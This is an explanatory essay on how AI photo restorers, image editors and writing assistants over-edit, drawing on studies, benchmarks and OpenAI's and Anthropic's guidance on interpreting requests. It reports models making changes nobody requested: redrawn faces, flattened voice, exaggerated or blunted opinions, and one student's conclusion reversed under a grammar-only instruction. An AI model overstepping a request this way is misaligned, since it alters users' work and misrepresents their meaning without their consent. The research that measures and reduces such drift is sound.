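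PetaPixel's *‘Restoring’ Old Photos With AI Is a Fundamentally Broken Concept* argues that the process is at fault, not the quality of the technology. If a scan doesn't contain a detail, someone has to make it up, whether by hand or with AI. In one example, the tool had colored a young man's patterned jacket blue in a black-and-white portrait. The critic asked how anyone could know it was blue, and he thought the face now belonged to somebody else.

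The critic is right about the jacket, because even a better model couldn't recover its colour from the scan alone. But the face filled much of the frame, and the scan held plenty of information about it that the tool could have kept. Losing that information is a technical fault that a better tool could fix. The critic's argument also doesn't apply to removing a scratch, where the surrounding pixels usually show what belongs underneath.

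ON1's public reply, *Restore AI Great or Grotesque Real Photo Restoration Results*, concedes that the tool gave the writer's father brown eyes instead of blue in an early-1950s portrait. The writer called the colour an "educated guess" and corrected it with a short prompt. He also showed a photograph of a house with women in the doorway, whose faces were each about 28 pixels square. He acknowledged that nobody could know whether the rebuilt faces were accurate, and that most people wouldn't frame the result.

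The portrait is a good argument for using the tool when the user remembers the person. The son could see that the brown eyes were a mistake and fix them, but a great-grandchild with the same print might have accepted them and passed them on. ON1 sensibly tells users to recognise "what's being recovered vs. what's being estimated", but it is hard to tell the two apart in a finished picture.

The released version seems better, though faces are still a weakness. ON1's *What to Expect from Restore AI* calls them the hardest part and describes the result as a starting point for further work. Life after Photoshop's *ON1 Photo RAW 2026.4 Max's Restore AI process is truly remarkable* is an enthusiastic review, but the reviewer had to adjust some faces to improve the likeness, and the tool still changed faces in his blurriest pictures. He found this disconcerting in photographs of relatives. Fstoppers'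 *ON1 Photo Raw 2026.4's Restore AI Can Fix Old Photos* describes a video in which the tool repaired a creased, yellowed print, then sharpened and colourised it automatically. Someone who only wanted the creases removed would have to undo the colour.

### Why an edit spreads

AI image tools can make unrequested changes even when the request is specific. Someone who asks a tool to add a lamp to a room may find that it has also smoothed the skin of the people there. *DLEBench* (2026), a test of edits to small objects, distinguishes two faults. A model can change too much of the object it was told to edit, such as by altering a car's shape when the user wanted a new colour, or it can change the object's surroundings.

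The area around an edit changes because many AI image tools redraw the whole picture. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in two open models, Qwen-Image-Edit and Step1X-Edit. The software divides the source picture into small patches and encodes each one as numbers. The new picture begins as random noise, which the model removes over a series of steps (28 in the paper's tests). At every step, each patch of the new picture can use information from the user's words, the source patches and the other new patches.

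The source image guides the edit, but the model doesn't copy any of it directly into the result. The model has to redraw even the parts that should stay the same, such as a fox, and nothing in its design marks those parts as ones it must not change. In one example, Qwen-Image-Edit changed the tone of a person's portrait while adding something else, and in another it moved an elephant while removing a different object.

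### Keeping the edit in its place

The simplest remedy is a mask, an outline of the area that the tool may change. Drawing one by hand is tedious, so researchers have tried to make the software find the area itself.

A method by He, Wang and colleagues uses the model's internal workings to find the area to edit while the picture is being generated. To remove an object, the method finds it among the patches of the source picture. To add an object, it looks in the emerging new picture, since the object isn't in the source. To replace one object with another, it searches both pictures. At three points during the process, the method resets everything outside the area to match the source, with the right amount of noise added for that stage, and the model then continues.

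In another approach, *SR-Edit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model make a quick trial edit, then compares it with the source pixel by pixel. It treats large, connected differences as the intended edit and small, scattered ones as drift. It then steers the drifting areas back towards the source and repeats the check on the improved result. On pictures where people had marked the area to be edited, this raised the similarity between the rest of the picture and the source from 0.87 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. Qwen-Image-Edit took about 75 seconds per picture with the method and 54 without it.

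Wang and colleagues' method works only if the model's unwanted changes are small. If the model redraws a whole face while adding a hat, the face may also show up as a large, connected difference, and the method could then keep the mistake. The method can also hold back too much of the requested change. When a user asked it to replace a wooden cabin with a tent, it produced a mixture of the two.

*Agent Banana* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break a request into single steps. For each step, the system cuts the relevant area out of the full-resolution picture, edits only that piece and blends it back in. It then checks the result and can retry or undo the step. This automates the advice in OpenAI's prompting guide to paste an approved edit into the original file.

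These methods can make the editor less likely to do what the user asked. The table gives scores out of 100 from two benchmarks, one of 572 pictures and one of 96 sessions with three edits each. Scores are comparable only within a benchmark. GRAG is an earlier method for reducing unwanted changes.

| Benchmark and editor | Following the instruction | Leaving the rest alone |
|---|---|---|
| EdiVal-Bench: Qwen-Image-Edit | 70.8 | 90.1 |
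| EdiVal-Bench: with GRAG | 67.3 | 93.3 |
| EdiVal-Bench: with the method of He, Wang and colleagues | 71.2 | 94.4 |
| HDD-Bench: Nano Banana Pro | 91.1 | 86.1 |
| HDD-Bench: Agent Banana | 84.9 | 87.1 |

GRAG gained about three points on preservation and lost about three and a half on following instructions. Agent Banana gained one point on preservation and lost six on following instructions, although a separate measure of background preservation rose more clearly, from 0.72 to 0.84. He, Wang and colleagues avoided this trade-off in this test, so it isn't inevitable. But when their method kept resetting the surroundings until late in the process, it left visible seams around the edited objects.

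A benchmark's overall score can hide poor preservation. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,740 cases, in which a judging model works through a checklist for each picture. For edits to a single image, completing the request counts for 60% of the basic score, while preservation and visual quality count for 20% each. A flawless-looking edit that did everything the user asked but preserved nothing could therefore score 4 out of 5. GPT-Image-2, the best of the 15 model set-ups tested on these edits, averaged 4.08. It surely preserved a good deal, but the overall score alone isn't enough to establish that. The benchmark also scores preservation separately.

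All these methods work best when the edit applies to a specific part of the image, which is why Wang and colleagues left changes of style and viewpoint out of their tests. A request to "mend the torn corner" identifies the area to change and implies that the rest should be left alone. "Enhance this" could apply to every pixel, so someone would have to decide what needs enhancing before a mask could protect anything.

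### Faces after several edits

People often edit a picture in stages, asking for a new background, then warmer light, then a tighter crop. The model usually redraws its previous result for each request, so small errors can build up.

Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, measured how well image tools preserve faces using face-recognition software, which gives a higher score the more closely two faces match. Over four successive edits, GPT-Image-2's score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 and Nano Banana 2's from 0.65 to 0.50. When a face took up less than a tenth of the picture's height, as it may in a group portrait, Nano Banana 2 averaged about 0.49, compared with 0.70 for large faces.

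Some of the fall over four edits may come from the requests rather than from drift. The edits included requests such as turning the head, adding sunglasses and zooming out, which make a face harder to match even in a real photograph. But when the researchers added their own identity system to GPT-Image-2, the score fell only from 0.79 to 0.70 over the same kinds of edits, so the requests probably don't explain the whole decline.

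That system learns a person's appearance from several photographs and passes it to whichever image model is in use. The researchers work for Phota Labs, which sells the system, and they scored most results against the same photographs it had learned from, which favours their product. Their restoration test is fairer because it compares each repaired face with a clean version of the damaged photograph. In that test, the system raised GPT-Image-2's score from 0.67 to 0.81 and Nano Banana 2's from 0.71 to 0.81, and the advantage grew as the damage worsened. The extra photographs supply details that the damaged one has lost, but many families have only one photograph of an ancestor.

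Ren and colleagues also collected about 1,000 judgements on pictures of ten people, accepting them only from the subjects themselves or people who knew them. The raters preferred the versions made with the identity system. The company's interest is a reason for some caution here as well, but this is a better way to judge a likeness than asking strangers, who don't know the person's usual expressions and so can't tell when one is missing.

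Repeated editing changes backgrounds as well as faces, and some measurements hide this. Ye and colleagues scored how well editors preserved the background by comparing each picture with the one before it, and several editors seemed to improve with each edit. They suspect that after a few rounds the background already had the textures the model tends to produce, so redrawing it changed little. The picture could therefore be moving further from the user's photograph even as the score improved. A fair test would compare every version with the original photograph.

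### Newer models

Image models have changed since most of these tests. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (8 September 2026) says that the new model better preserves the subjects of reference photographs and follows instructions more reliably over several rounds of editing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT* adds that users can attach comments to a picture "to change only what you want", which lets them show where an edit should go without drawing a mask. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* claims only that edits retain "more of the details".

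Neither Nano Banana study covers this model. Ren and colleagues included one version of it, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, and still concluded that current image models are weak at preserving identity. In its guide, OpenAI advises checking each edit even with the later GPT-Image-2.6. Someone editing a family portrait can do this by keeping the original scan open beside each result and comparing the faces.

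## What do AI writing assistants change when asked to improve a text?

Writing assistants over-edit too. A chatbot asked to improve an essay usually returns a new version of the whole essay, and may change sentences that needed no work. Human editors are also tempted to over-edit, and their profession has a rule against it.

### The copyeditor's rule

Copyeditors correct a text shortly before publication. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Copyeditor's Handbook* for the norm that copyeditors make small, targeted changes and preserve the author's voice. If they suspect a mistake in the substance, they normally ask the author rather than fix it. These norms resemble the conservators' principle of minimal intervention, except that the author is usually available to refuse a change.

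Other kinds of editor have more freedom. In 1980 Gordon Lish, an editor at the publisher Knopf, cut the manuscript of a story collection by Raymond Carver by more than half. In one story, a car hits a boy on his birthday. Carver's version ends after the boy's death, with the baker who made his birthday cake feeding his parents warm rolls. Lish removed about three-quarters of the story, called it "The Bath" and ended it before the reader learns whether the boy will live. Carver wrote to Lish begging him to stop the book, but then gave way. The book came out in 1981 as *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love* and made Carver famous for a spare style that was partly Lish's.

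Some readers still prefer Lish's versions, so his cuts may well have been an improvement. But they were not faithful to Carver's intention, which is unusually well documented. Carver published the boy's story again in 1983 at close to its full length, and the full earlier manuscript appeared in 2009 as *Beginners*. A writer can object to an edit that readers admire, so their praise doesn't settle whether the editor overstepped.

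### Minimal edits and fluency edits

Researchers who build grammar-correction software drew a similar distinction years before chatbots were common. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) describes minimal edits as those that fix grammar, spelling and punctuation but keep the original phrasing. Fluency edits may also replace words and restructure sentences so that the text sounds like a native speaker's. If a learner writes "I am agree that phones make people lonely in nowadays," a minimal edit gives "I agree that phones make people lonely nowadays," while a fluency edit might give "I agree that our phones are isolating us." Both are correct English, but the minimal edit keeps nearly all of the learner's wording.

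The standard tests of minimal editing, from 2014 and 2019, compare a program's changes with those of human annotators. Precision is the share of the program's changes that the annotators also made, and recall is the share of the annotators' changes that the program found. The combined score gives more weight to precision because researchers consider a wrong correction worse than a missed error, as *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains. That makes sense for learners, who may think a needless correction means their sentence was wrong.

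Older correction programs tended to miss errors. Language models find more of them but also rewrite sentences that were fine. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* traces this to their training, which first teaches them to predict likely text and then to follow instructions flexibly. Both stages favour fluent output, so the models tend to edit for fluency even when asked for minimal edits.

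### Essays that changed their argument

Abdulhai and colleagues asked whether such drift changes what a text argues as well as how it sounds. They first had 100 American adults each write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and gave the other 55 a chatbot, based on GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. They classed the 28 people who generated less than 40% of their text with the chatbot, or none, as light users and the other 27 as heavy users.

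A language model then classified each essay as for the proposition, against it or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone.

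The result on neutrality is weaker than it looks because only access to the chatbot was randomly assigned. Participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. Nobody recorded their opinions beforehand, so a neutral essay may have represented its author's view accurately. Heavy users also let the chatbot write much of the essay, which is different from asking it to improve a finished draft.

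The researchers' work on student essays comes closer to that request. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students had each written an opinion piece about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they could compare each AI revision with the one the student had actually made. They used five instructions:

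- **General:** revise the essay.
- **"Minimal":** rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count.
- **Grammar:** revise the essay for grammar.
- **Completion:** finish the essay from its first paragraph.
- **Expansion:** add detail and depth.

They ran each instruction both with and without the expert's comments.

They measured meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The AI revisions mostly moved them further and largely in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the students' essays. Completion and expansion moved them furthest, which is unsurprising because both involve adding material.

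The style changed as well. Students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Under the general instruction, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives. They also used more positive and more negative words, so the essays became more emotional but sounded less personal. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale of vocabulary change where 0 means identical word counts. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which changed the essays' meaning least, averaged 0.48 under the general instruction.

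One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because their advantages did not outweigh their lasting drawbacks. When Claude 3.5 Haiku revised this for grammar, it reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. It also deleted "perhaps" and wrote that America should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The new sentence is grammatical but makes little sense, since it gives a reason for going ahead and then advises waiting.

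Another student opened by saying that not having to pay attention while driving "is cool", but dying because of a computer's mistake is not. When revising, the student added more about hackers but kept that sentence and the conclusion that self-driving cars would be more of a hindrance than a help. GPT-5 mini changed "is cool" to "sounds appealing" under both the grammar and the "minimal" instructions. Under the "minimal" instructions, it also replaced the student's conclusion with the much milder claim that the cars "present serious trade-offs".

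### How minimal was "minimal"?

The instruction labelled "minimal" told the model to rewrite the essay and limited only its length. These results therefore don't quite support the claim that models alter meaning even when asked for the smallest possible edit, though people have cited them as evidence for it. With the expert's comments included, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed more of the vocabulary under this instruction (0.57) than under the general one (0.48).

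The grammar instruction was narrower and worked fairly well without the expert's comments. On one embedding measure, GPT-5 mini's grammar revisions moved the essays by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.24 for its "minimal" revisions. On a different measure, adding the expert's comments roughly tripled the shift from the same model's grammar revisions, from 0.013 to 0.042. Those comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, which conflicted with the request to revise for grammar. Some of the changes in meaning probably came from the model responding to both.

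Abdulhai and colleagues treat the student's own revision as the best guide to what an edit should have been, which is reasonable for judging fidelity. But a student may make only small changes because they are tired, and these students had just received an expert's comments on what to improve. In some essays, a larger change may therefore have been a better response to those comments. Even so, no instruction or comment could have called for reversing a student's argument.

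### Personal stories in a common style

Voice matters more in a personal story than in an opinion piece, because readers take the way someone tells a story as a sign of what it was like to be there. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) collected 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from sources including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcribed oral histories. He had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. The prompts were to improve the story "while preserving its meaning", to improve it "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone", and simply to rewrite it.

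He measured 13 features that scholars use to describe style or identify authors. The table shows the average change across the three models when they were prompted to improve the story and preserve its meaning.

| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Function words, such as "the", "of" and "was" | −8% |
| Share of the text made up of its commonest words | −12% |
| Vocabulary richness, based on words used only once (Honoré's R) | +33% |
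| Vocabulary variety along the text (MTLD) | +53% |
| Repetition of words (Yule's K) | −20% |
| Word length | +9% |
| Variety of three-character sequences | +3% |
| Sentence length | +7% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Dashes | +326% |
| Contractions, such as "can't" | −31% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Emotion words | +14% |

All three models, each from a different company, moved all 13 features in the same direction. The count of 13 overstates the agreement somewhat, because several features measure vocabulary and tend to move together, but the agreement is still striking. Asking only for a rewrite had nearly the same effect, so the word "improve" wasn't responsible. Dashes are the easiest change to spot. 26% of the original stories contained at least one, compared with 72% of the rewrites.

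The models seem to have pulled stories towards a common style instead of making them all more formal, since contractions became rarer in the oral histories but slightly more common in recollections that were formal to begin with. In one story about a break-up, GPT-5.4 changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying" and split a breathless run of clauses into separate sentences. It kept all the main events but made the narrator sound as if she had already calmed down.

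Van Nuenen then tested whether style alone could link each rewrite to its source among the 300 originals. Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. Style matching found the right source for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, but for only 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Because the stories are short, they are difficult to match by style, so these figures are more useful for comparing the models than for judging how much of a writer's style survived.

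### What happened when he asked for the voice

Van Nuenen found that asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of their changes by 32%, from a Cohen's d of 1.11 to 0.76. Cohen's d divides the average change by a measure of how much the texts or their changes vary. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect, so the remaining changes were still close to large.

The request worked much better for some features than for others. It cut the increases in word length and emotion words by about 55% and brought contractions back, with GPT-5.4 and Claude using slightly more of them than the originals had. But it reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only about 10–15%, and vocabulary variety still rose by 35%. The models also kept removing words such as "because" and "therefore" and adding phrases of hindsight such as "looking back", so the narrators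 explained less and reflected more than in the originals.

Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. His results only partly fit this. The models had removed contractions, and the request restored them, while the extra variety the models had added to the vocabulary largely stayed. A simpler explanation might be that models associate contractions and emotional words with voice, but not the frequency of "the" and "was". No one has directly tested either explanation.

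Asking Claude to preserve the writer's voice partly backfired, because its rewrites became more alike in style than they were under the ordinary prompt. This did not happen with GPT-5.4 and happened only slightly with Gemini. One person had written about messaging a stranger online and feeling happy at having made someone's day better. Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and closed with a reflection on small, unplanned kindness. It seems to have interpreted "voice" as literary feeling, which this writer had shown little of.

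### Did the meaning change or only the style?

Van Nuenen reports that the rewrites kept most of the original meaning. This seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues, but the studies differ in almost every way that could affect the results.

| | Abdulhai and colleagues | van Nuenen |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 86 opinion essays on one topic | 300 personal stories on many topics |
| Models | Smaller, faster ones from 2024 and 2025 | Leading ones from early 2026 |
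| Prompts | Five, none of which asked the model to keep the meaning | Three, one of which asked for this |
| Comparison | The author's own revision | Pairs of unrelated stories |
| Finding on meaning | A larger shift than the author made | Average similarity of 0.84–0.90 |

Better models and a request to preserve meaning probably account for some of the difference, but the choice of comparison may matter more. Both studies used versions of the same small embedding model, MiniLM-L6-v2, but interpreted its output against different baselines. Van Nuenen's similarity scores look high beside the 0.22 that unrelated stories score, but any rewrite should easily exceed that, because a rewritten story about a break-up is still about a break-up. Abdulhai and colleagues compared essays on a single topic, where even a modest shift stands out against the small changes that students made.

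Neither measure reliably detects a reversed argument. "The benefits don't outweigh the drawbacks" and "the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits" contain the same words, so an embedding may place them very close together. A revision can therefore score as highly similar to the original and still seriously change its meaning. Embeddings also respond to wording as well as content, so part of the shift in the student essays may have been a change of style rather than meaning.

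Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested more directly whether a polished text can hide a changed claim. He took passages on 80 scientific topics and planted one alteration in each, such as making a claim more certain or precise, or saying that something happens more often. Four AI judges then decided whether the meaning had stayed the same. They wrongly approved the altered sentence 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite than when it was the only change. A short checklist of the commitments to look for reduced these false approvals by 24 to 76 points. A passage can therefore keep its overall message but lose a "may" or a "sometimes", and judging by a general impression of similarity is a poor way to detect the loss.

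Second-language writing falls between the two genres. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *The Cost of Perfect English*, had four models polish 106 argumentative essays by Chinese university students. Words that address or include the reader, such as "you" and "we", fell from about 17 per thousand words to between 2 and 5. Gemini 1.5 halved the number of hedges such as "perhaps", while DeepSeek V3.2 added a few. Liu and Zhu judged from sample passages that the main arguments had survived. Their prompt asked for "elite American/British academic discourse", which may explain the changes. Liu and Zhu acknowledge this and call for a comparison with a neutral prompt.

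I think the two main studies are compatible. Models usually keep the topic and the main events or arguments, nearly always change the style, and sometimes change how strongly, or even in which direction, an author argues. This last change does more damage in an opinion essay than in most personal stories, because conveying the strength of the claim is much of the essay's purpose.

### Do writers mind?

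Carver minded, but neither study shows whether the people whose writing it used would have. The students never saw the AI versions of their essays, and van Nuenen took his stories from an existing collection without consulting their writers. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) did ask writers, in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version from the person's paragraph, their bullet points, or only their rating of how much they agreed. The writers could edit this version before choosing between it and their own.

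Participants chose the AI version 63% of the time, and they edited it in only 23% of cases. Just over half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Convenience can't explain this preference, because they had already written their own paragraphs.

More than 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which involved AI. The AI versions made writers seem clearer and better informed, which the writers had said they would welcome, but also more extreme in their views, which most had said they would not want. Warning writers about this made no reliable difference to what they chose.

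These readers saw more extreme opinions, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues found more neutral essays. This is probably because Röttger and colleagues always told the model what the writer thought, which gave it a position to argue for. In the trial about money and happiness, participants could ask for an essay without giving an opinion, in which case a model may well set out both sides. If so, a writing assistant can exaggerate a writer's opinion when it is told what that is, and produce a bland one when it has to infer it.

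The preference for AI versions is good evidence that people like them, at least for short political paragraphs with little at stake. It is weaker evidence that the versions are faithful. A writer may feel that a more confident paragraph is what they meant, and there is no separate record of their intent to check that against. Someone who wants improvement may not mind, but readers will form an opinion of the writer from the result, and the writers disliked some of the impressions they gave.

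### Getting a smaller edit

Better instructions can considerably reduce unwanted changes when the user wants only corrections. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) told three small open models to fix grammar, spelling and punctuation and change nothing else. The models altered 3–6% of the tokens (words or parts of words). When asked to "polish this message before I send it", one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, altered 36%. Abdulhai and colleagues used the wording "Revise this essay for grammar", which doesn't explicitly rule out other changes.

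Asking for polish while keeping the tone worked less reliably. One model ignored the request to keep the tone, and another followed it by changing almost nothing. Chen and Chen argue that this is hard to avoid, because the features that convey anger or rudeness are often the ones that style guides treat as faults. When asked only to polish, Llama removed swearing from 82% of the messages that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84% of those that had it. A furious message and a mildly dismissive one could come out almost equally polite. To do better, the model would have to distinguish exclamation marks typed carelessly from those typed in anger, which may not be possible from the message alone.

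Karpo and Chernodub tested seven larger models on minimal correction. Telling the models to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase raised precision for most of them, but they also missed more errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision rose by 21 percentage points, to 74%, when it also received examples, a list of 25 permitted types of correction, and 15 sentences at a time. Further changes to the prompt raised it to 82%, matching the best single model trained specifically for the task.

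Models consistently left more sentences unchanged when given several at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% unchanged when it received them one by one and 51% when it received 120 together. Karpo and Chernodub guess that a model with more text to attend to has less capacity for stylistic rewriting, though they didn't test this. They used unrelated sentences, so the effect might be smaller in a continuous essay.

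Other methods filter the changes after the model has made them. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) has one model correct the same sentence several times and keeps only the edits that recur. The model should correct a real error the same way in most attempts, while its stylistic changes should vary. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) lets a model overcorrect, then removes excess edits in a separate step. The paper also reports an experiment in which a language model had to find the balance itself, given an overcorrected and an undercorrected version of each sentence. Performance fell even though the changes were marked.

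Developers can also train a model to leave good sentences alone. The specially trained system that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched for precision was a version of Google's Gemma 2. According to Karpo and Chernodub, its developers gradually raised the share of training examples that needed no correction. Earlier projects had often discarded such examples, so their models had little chance to learn when to leave a sentence unchanged.

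Preserving a writer's opinion while improving the writing is harder. When Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction telling the model to keep the writer's stance, it exaggerated slightly less, but the difference could have been chance. They then had the model produce several versions and used other models, trained on readers' ratings, to pick the version whose stance seemed closest to the writer's. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but it also made the paragraphs seem less clear and confident, and the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. A company that judges its writing assistant by user preference would have a reason not to adopt this method.

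Writers can restore their own voice by hand. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI drafts to match their personal style. Some reworked the model's sentences, while others added new ones. They also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents, for instance by changing "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". In an exploratory analysis, edits that made the text less acceptable as standard English brought it closer to the person's usual writing, which suggests that nonstandard English is part of what makes a text recognisably someone's.

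Minimal editing protects an author's phrasing but not their errors, which is a problem when the errors are deliberate. The standard tests use essays by people learning English, who mostly want their mistakes corrected. A program that performed perfectly on these tests would probably change "wor" to "was" in the Yorkshire grandmother's letter as a spelling correction. It could remove her accent with very few changes, unless somebody had told it that she spelled that way on purpose.

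## How should a tool work out whether the user wants fidelity or improvement?

The same spelling correction can help one writer and erase another's accent, so a tool needs some idea of what the user wants before it edits. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have each published a document on how their models should interpret requests. Both use examples from writing and programming, which apply fairly well to old portraits and letters.

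### What the developers have written

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training Claude, says the model should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. A user who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so making substantive edits to the content would be too liberal.

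Claude should also consider the goal behind the request and standards the user might not think to mention. While fixing one bug in a program, it should point out any others it notices but not necessarily fix them, and it shouldn't switch to a different programming language. If it disagrees with the user's preferred fix, it can object but should then do it the user's way. An editor taking the same approach would query a doubtful date in a family history instead of changing it, and would keep the writer's voice without being told to.

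OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on rules. Its passage on overstepping covers requests to transform text, for instance by translating or reformatting it. The model should change nothing the user didn't ask it to change, a rule similar to minimal intervention in conservation. In a chat, it may mention that something else looks wrong. In OpenAI's example, a user wants type labels added to a short program that finds the smallest number in a list. The program wrongly starts from zero, so it returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. The model should add the labels, leave this bug alone and point it out underneath. It may change the starting value from 0 to 0.0, because the labels require that.

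Elsewhere in the Model Spec, OpenAI says the model should aim for "delightful surprise" and take some risks where that suits the task, as in brainstorming or artistic collaboration, but not at the expense of truthfulness, clarity or usefulness. When the model is uncertain, it should first look for the answer in the context, and weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. It should normally make an attempt and tell the user what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

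OpenAI gives the rule on overstepping more authority than the passages on creativity and uncertainty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that context alone can override a low-ranking default, but only an explicit instruction can override a default at the level of the overstepping rule. So if a user asks for a translation in a jokey message, the tone alone doesn't permit the tool to make the text funnier.

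These passages come from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later versions. The December 2025 version added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 version covered relationships with teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and clarity about what a model can do. Neither summary mentions overstepping, creativity or clarifying questions, but both versions included small edits, so the current wording may differ slightly. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* page still described the constitution as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude.

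### Where the rules settle a request

Suppose the user asks a chatbot to type out the Yorkshire grandmother's letter. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should keep both "wor" and the accidental "the the", and may mention them afterwards. Anthropic's guidance leads to the same result, since changing her spelling would interpret "type out" too liberally. If the user asks for better flow in their own chapter about her, Claude should not change the content, including any "perhaps" that limits a claim.

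"Mend the torn corner" is nearly as clear. OpenAI's rule on transformations mentions only text, but the same reasoning would rule out smoothing the skin or changing the backdrop. That reasoning doesn't settle what to do about the father's missing hand. In a similar case in the Model Spec, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should ask for the name of the medicine, not answer that it looks like ibuprofen. An invented hand is much less dangerous than an invented drug name, but the picture would show the hand without marking it as a guess.

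Parts of the guidance conflict when the user writes "improve this" above the letter. A rule against changing aspects that the user didn't mention helps little when the user mentioned none. The passage on creativity could support "I was so surprised and delighted to see you", but the condition about truthfulness counts against it, since the grandmother expressed no delight. If the user were turning the letter into a short story, the added delight might be what they wanted.

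Askell and colleagues tell Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, while OpenAI more often wants an attempt first. OpenAI gives examples of both. If a user wants a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should ask what sort of card they have in mind, because a generic one would be nearly useless. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, it should assume they mean the city in New York and say so. "Enhance this" above the portrait is partly like the Rochester request, because a scan with the dust removed and the contrast corrected is useful to almost anyone, but choosing a face for the blurred daughter is more like writing the card, because the model doesn't know what she looks like.

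Neither company treats doing little as automatically safe. Askell and colleagues write that failing to help usually has a downside, even when it is justified. A user who wanted a colour portrait for a birthday could reasonably complain if the tool only removed some dust from the grey scan.

The user's wishes may not decide the matter. An app developer's instructions outrank the user's under OpenAI's Model Spec, so the maker of a photo app could tell the model to beautify every face, even when the user asked only for a corner of the picture to be repaired. OpenAI trusts that developers who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors, but that works only if users notice what the app has done. Anthropic likewise lets companies adjust Claude's defaults within Anthropic's policies. When an app passes the model's output straight to other software, OpenAI tells the model to proceed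 despite some ambiguity rather than ask, so the model behind a one-tap "Enhance" button built this way would have to guess whether the user wants fidelity or improvement.

Both documents describe intended behaviour, and models don't always match it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, which may have raised its own score. The test averaged fewer than three prompts per clause, so the overall figures can't show how reliably a model avoids overstepping. It also left out images.

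### Evidence about what the user wants

When a request is vague, a tool can start with the verb. "Transcribe", "proofread" and "mend" suggest fidelity, while "polish", "modernise" and "jazz up" suggest improvement. "Restore" should suggest fidelity too, but people on the Reddit forum for old photographs also use it for colourising. The user may not have chosen the verb, though. Someone who taps a button marked "Enhance", or accepts Google's suggestion of "make it better", is using the company's word.

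The kind of work also helps show what the user wants. People probably want fidelity more often for a historical letter than for a sales slide or a photograph of a sofa they hope to sell. But a picture's appearance is a poor guide to its use. A sepia portrait may be a recent selfie with a filter, and a cheerful selfie may be for a passport, which needs an accurate face. An apparent fault may also be deliberate, like the smeared digital video of *28 Days Later*.

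Conservators' restraint suits finished works, so a tool should look for signs of whether the work is finished. A signature or a postmark suggests that it is, while comments in the margin and half-written sentences suggest a draft. File names are almost useless, because people often keep revising a file after naming it "final". Even knowing whether a work is finished doesn't always settle what the user wants. A published novelist revising a finished book for a new edition may want bold suggestions, while a scholar will want a dead poet's last manuscript left incomplete, even if it breaks off in the middle of a line.

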